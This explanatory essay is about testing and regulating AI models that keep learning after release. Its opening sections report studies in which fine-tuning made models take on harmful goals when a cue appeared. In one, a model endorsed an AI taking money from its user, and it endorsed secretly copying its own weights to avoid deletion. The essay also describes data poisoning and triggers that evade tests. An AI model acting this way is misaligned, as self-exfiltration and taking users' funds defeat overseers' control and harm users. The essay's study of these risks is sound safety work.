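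Filtering the training data may not prevent such effects. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a paper in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, so a tester who never mentioned 1984 would have seen only the benevolent goals.

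These researchers chose their training material to produce surprises. Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, tested a single new fact, which is closer to what a model might learn in deployment. Juggins generated 6,903 documents in which a research consortium concludes in 2027 that the most advanced language models count as moral persons, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model was asked 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet as payment for degrading work. It almost never sided with the AI before the training, but did so in 38% of its answers afterwards.

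Juggins also used Petri, an automated auditing tool, for longer conversations with the model in seven scenarios. In one, about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion, although the fictional report was about 11 other models. In five workplace scenarios, including two about an imminent shutdown, it behaved much as it had before training. In the remaining scenario, it began to make up tool calls, which seems to have been ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

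This result is rough because it comes from a short course project with only four or five conversations per scenario. But it suggests how a before-and-after test could miss a change. The change seemed to appear only when there was a cue, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", so a test without one might not have detected it.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that learning a new fact can also lead a model to apply it in unrelated contexts. An assistant that had learned the payment-testing rule might start using the shared database for tests of other code. A false belief may also be harder to correct once it is in the weights. In experiments published on Anthropic's alignment blog, a model fine-tuned to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, still asserted this after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Models that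 had only read a false claim in their context tended to abandon it when challenged.

When a service learns from its users, outsiders can influence its weights by deliberately submitting misleading ratings or corrections, which is called data poisoning. Developers can limit how much any one account contributes, screen the data and watch for sudden changes in behaviour. Screening helps less when each example looks harmless, so developers also need a reliable way to undo an update.

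### Repeating an experiment

Juggins could measure the effect of the new fact only because the original Qwen model was still available. If the model had also been learning from other users overnight, nobody could have told whether the documents or the other updates had produced the 38%.

A researcher who can't return a model to an identical state can't repeat a measurement exactly. If the model refuses a request on Monday and accepts it on Thursday, the difference could come from random token sampling, which repeated runs would average out, or from three days of learning, which they wouldn't. Matched controls also become impossible, because they require two copies with the same starting weights. To measure the effect of a batch of medical data, for example, a researcher trains one copy on it and the other on neutral text. Before-and-after tests also require the earlier model to still be available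 when someone thinks of a new question.

Testing a model that learns from every exchange changes the model, so its answer to the last of 100 questions could depend on the order of the first 99. Mirtaheri and colleagues could compare five task orders because they started each run from the same weights.

Saved checkpoints solve most of this, and storing them is cheap. Thomson Reuters' 397-billion-parameter model takes up about 800 GB at two bytes per parameter. Saving it every five hours for a year would take 1.4 petabytes, or about 70 hard drives of 20 terabytes. A developer could then search for the update that introduced a fault by testing the middle version, then the middle of the half that must contain that update, and so on. If the fault persists once it appears, 11 tests are enough to find the update among the year's 1,752 versions. A log of the data used in each update would help the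 developer work out what went wrong.

But a log can't replace the checkpoints, because repeating the training may not reproduce the same weights. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same code with the same random seed on two graphics cards and got results 2.9 percentage points apart. Keeping every checkpoint conflicts with deletion requests, though, because an old checkpoint still contains what the model learned from the person making the request.

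Outside researchers also need access to frozen models. They already lose it when developers retire a model, as OpenAI is doing with the original GPT-5 snapshot. A developer that updates its model every few hours could meet most of researchers' needs by letting them test dated checkpoints. But it would have to keep hundreds of versions a year available, and no developer has promised anything like that.

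### Frozen weights and changing notes

If a frozen model has a memory, its evaluation can become outdated before the next release, although the Initiative treats it as valid until then. On the questions about the bitcoin wallet, putting a summary of the new fact in the model's context changed its answers more than fine-tuning did. Following Amodei's suggestion to forgo continual learning would therefore remove only part of the drift if the suggestion applied only to weight updates.

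Notes make the drift easier to study because a tester can copy them along with the agent's weights, restore its exact state, and run the same task with and without a particular note. But the tester has to remember to include the notes, because an agent is easiest to test with an empty memory.

### Gates, limits and rollback

Testing every checkpoint before release, as Cursor does with Composer, is probably the most practical answer to the Initiative's objection. But this catches only the problems that the tests can detect, and OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o.

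Frequent gates can also block many harmless updates or let small losses add up. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on each update, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a single alarm blocks an update, the developer will block 64% of harmless updates. If the developer instead tolerates a drop of half a point from the previous version, 40 updates in a row could pass and together lower the score by 20 points. Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor would prevent this, but the developer would still have to decide how much intended change to allow.

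The Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated. Distance between weights would be a poor measure. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, every weight stayed within its permitted range, yet the model was useless, with a perplexity of about two million. A simplified formula for predicting how far the model's outputs would drift gave estimates up to 383 times too low. Measuring the change in outputs directly is safer, but it covers only the prompts tested.

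The Initiative also proposes separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. An adapter on frozen weights separates them only partly, because it can still override a refusal that the base weights would have produced, though it does keep the fault from reaching other companies.

The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, will eventually let developers check the mechanisms behind refusals directly. If researchers knew of 50 internal features that produce refusals, for example, a program could inspect them after every batch of updates and might find damage before it showed in the model's behaviour. But current methods describe a fixed model, and the Initiative acknowledges that mature tools for following such features through training don't exist yet.

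Rollback is the most dependable of these safeguards, provided that the developer kept the checkpoint and notices the fault. It restores the earlier model but does not undo what the faulty one did. It cannot recall emails that an agent has sent, and customers still have to find the bad code the agent wrote.

### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

Liu and colleagues limit updates so that the file a developer released never has to change. Many developers release versions of their models with weights rounded to 4 bits. The file then stores one of 16 codes for each weight and a shared scale for each block of weights. All the values that round to the same code form a cell. Rounding discards the original weight's position within its cell, and In-Cell Learning stores new knowledge in that position.

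Suppose a released weight is 0.2, and everything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to it. Training can move the weight to 0.23, and rounding it again still gives 0.2. At 0.26 it would round to 0.3, and the file would change. To rule this out, the method calculates each weight as:

w = ŵ + M · tanh(z)

Here ŵ is the released value, M is the distance to the nearer edge of the cell minus a small margin, and z is the quantity training adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. With a margin of 1% of the cell's width, M is 0.049. If z is 1, tanh(z) is about 0.76 and the weight becomes 0.237. However large z gets, the weight stays below 0.249.

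A weight that stays inside its cell rounds to its old code by definition, so the file stays the same after any number of updates that keep every weight inside its cell. This requires the margin to be larger than the error from storing weights at limited precision, and the scales to stay fixed. Rounding programs normally recalculate the scale from the largest weight in each block, which can change another weight's code even if that weight hasn't moved. For example, suppose the permitted levels are 0, 0.5 and 1 times the largest weight. In a block with weights of 1.0 and 0.74, the second rounds to 0.5. If an update lowers the first weight to 0.95 and the program recalculates the scale, 0.74 is now 78% of the largest weight and rounds to the top level.

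Users receive the released file and a separate update. Deleting the update restores the original model exactly, and anyone with the served weights can verify them by rounding with the released scales. In two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 6.9 billion weights covered by the guarantee passed this check after each of six successive updates. In two other long runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one weight in 1.4 billion failed at the sixth update.

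The models learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts in a single update. In the six-update runs, which included replay, the 8-billion-parameter model kept at least 92.8% of what it had learned from each earlier task. But it learned about half as much from the last task as from the first.

Each update also uses up some of the room in the cells. In the smaller model, each one left 78% to 85% of the remaining room. At 80%, about a quarter of the original room would be left after six updates. The file is therefore permanent only until the next major version, when a developer can restore the room by rounding the weights again and issuing a new file. Rounding again changed up to 35% of the codes and lowered scores on general tests by an average of 0.8 points.

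The model can change even when its file doesn't, because users talk to the file plus the update. Over one cycle of six updates, the combination lost 13.7 points on a test of common sense and 3.0 to 4.7 points on three others. Liu and colleagues say that a certificate of behaviour doesn't carry over to the updated model, and that auditors would have to rerun their tests on the served weights.

An ordinary adapter in its own file also leaves the release untouched and is just as easy to remove. Limiting the update to the cells has a narrower benefit than the paper's title suggests. It reduced the damage to predictions on unrelated text in all 16 comparable runs where training had worked.

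The researchers divide their argument into eight links. One is a proof, six rest on measurements, and the eighth, whether a model can repeat this cycle indefinitely, remains open. The scales grew by a third over nine reissues in one sequence and showed no sign of levelling off. Most of the experiments were single runs, and they tested recall of facts, not skills. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that a model could use a newly learned programming library in working programs. They also disproved three of their own explanations with calculations on the fixed release. Other researchers can repeat these calculations, which would be impossible if the base model kept drifting.

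### The EU's exemption for planned learning

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning after release. Before a company puts a high-risk system it has developed on the market, such as one that screens job applicants, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the company determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

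The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a modification as substantial only if the provider didn't plan for it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. An unplanned weight update that does neither wouldn't require a new assessment, but the provider would have to test the system to confirm that.

The exemption suits narrow learning. For example, a bank could document that its credit-scoring system will re-estimate each month how well income predicts default, within stated limits on its errors. A provider can't easily list what a general assistant will learn from six months of conversations, because the assistant is meant to learn things nobody knows in advance. The provider might instead describe limits, such as a minimum accuracy for every group of applicants, and test each update against them. It is unclear whether regulators would accept limits in place of a description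 of the changes.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This duty is part of the Act's robustness rules. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in those rules.

None of this has been tested in practice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to July 8, postponed the main requirements. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws. The delay doesn't cover Article 43 itself, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

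The amended Act also has a possible loophole, because it generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Thousands of small weight updates may not count as such a change. A provider could therefore argue that a learning system released in 2027 remains exempt years later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

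### Thresholds and responsibility

A general coding assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, and lawmakers have mostly singled out powerful general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that learning in use would make compute thresholds a worse guide to what a model can do. In the experiment with the moral-personhood documents, for example, fine-tuning took roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model can therefore acquire new behaviour while moving almost no closer to that threshold.

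If every user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users, and an audit done before release would soon be out of date for all of them. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, expects this to create pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which could threaten users' privacy.

He also gives an example of how hard it could be to assign blame. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually leads it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it, and probably lacks the expertise to notice. Today the leading AI companies know the most about their models and have the most control over them, which makes them natural targets for regulation. If models learned in use, some of that control would shift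 to people who lack the companies' knowledge.

The AI Act has a partial answer for high-risk systems. A company that substantially modifies such a system takes over the provider's legal duties, and the 2026 amendments list the help it can generally expect from the original provider, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This is reasonable for a software company that retrains a model on purpose, but not for an insurance agent who has only used the product. The company that runs the update program chooses the training data and can test and reverse the result, so it would make more sense for that company to keep the main responsibility, even when the data come from a customer.

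### Approving changes in advance

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies on disclosure. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, but doesn't define a substantial modification. A single five-hour update probably wouldn't qualify, but a year of them might, and it would be unclear which update made a new report due.

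The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices. Since the law changed in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. For AI software, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds nodules in lung scans could plan to retrain it for new scanners and release each version only if it still found 95% of the nodules in a fixed set of test images.

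This is a working precedent for approving a process of change along with a particular version, and the EU's exemption is similar. The approach works because the device has a narrow purpose, so a fixed test can measure most of what matters. A plan for a general assistant would have to cover its coding, its medical advice, its refusals and anything else an update might disturb. An adapter that does one job for one company, such as writing tests for payment code, would be much easier to describe and check in advance.
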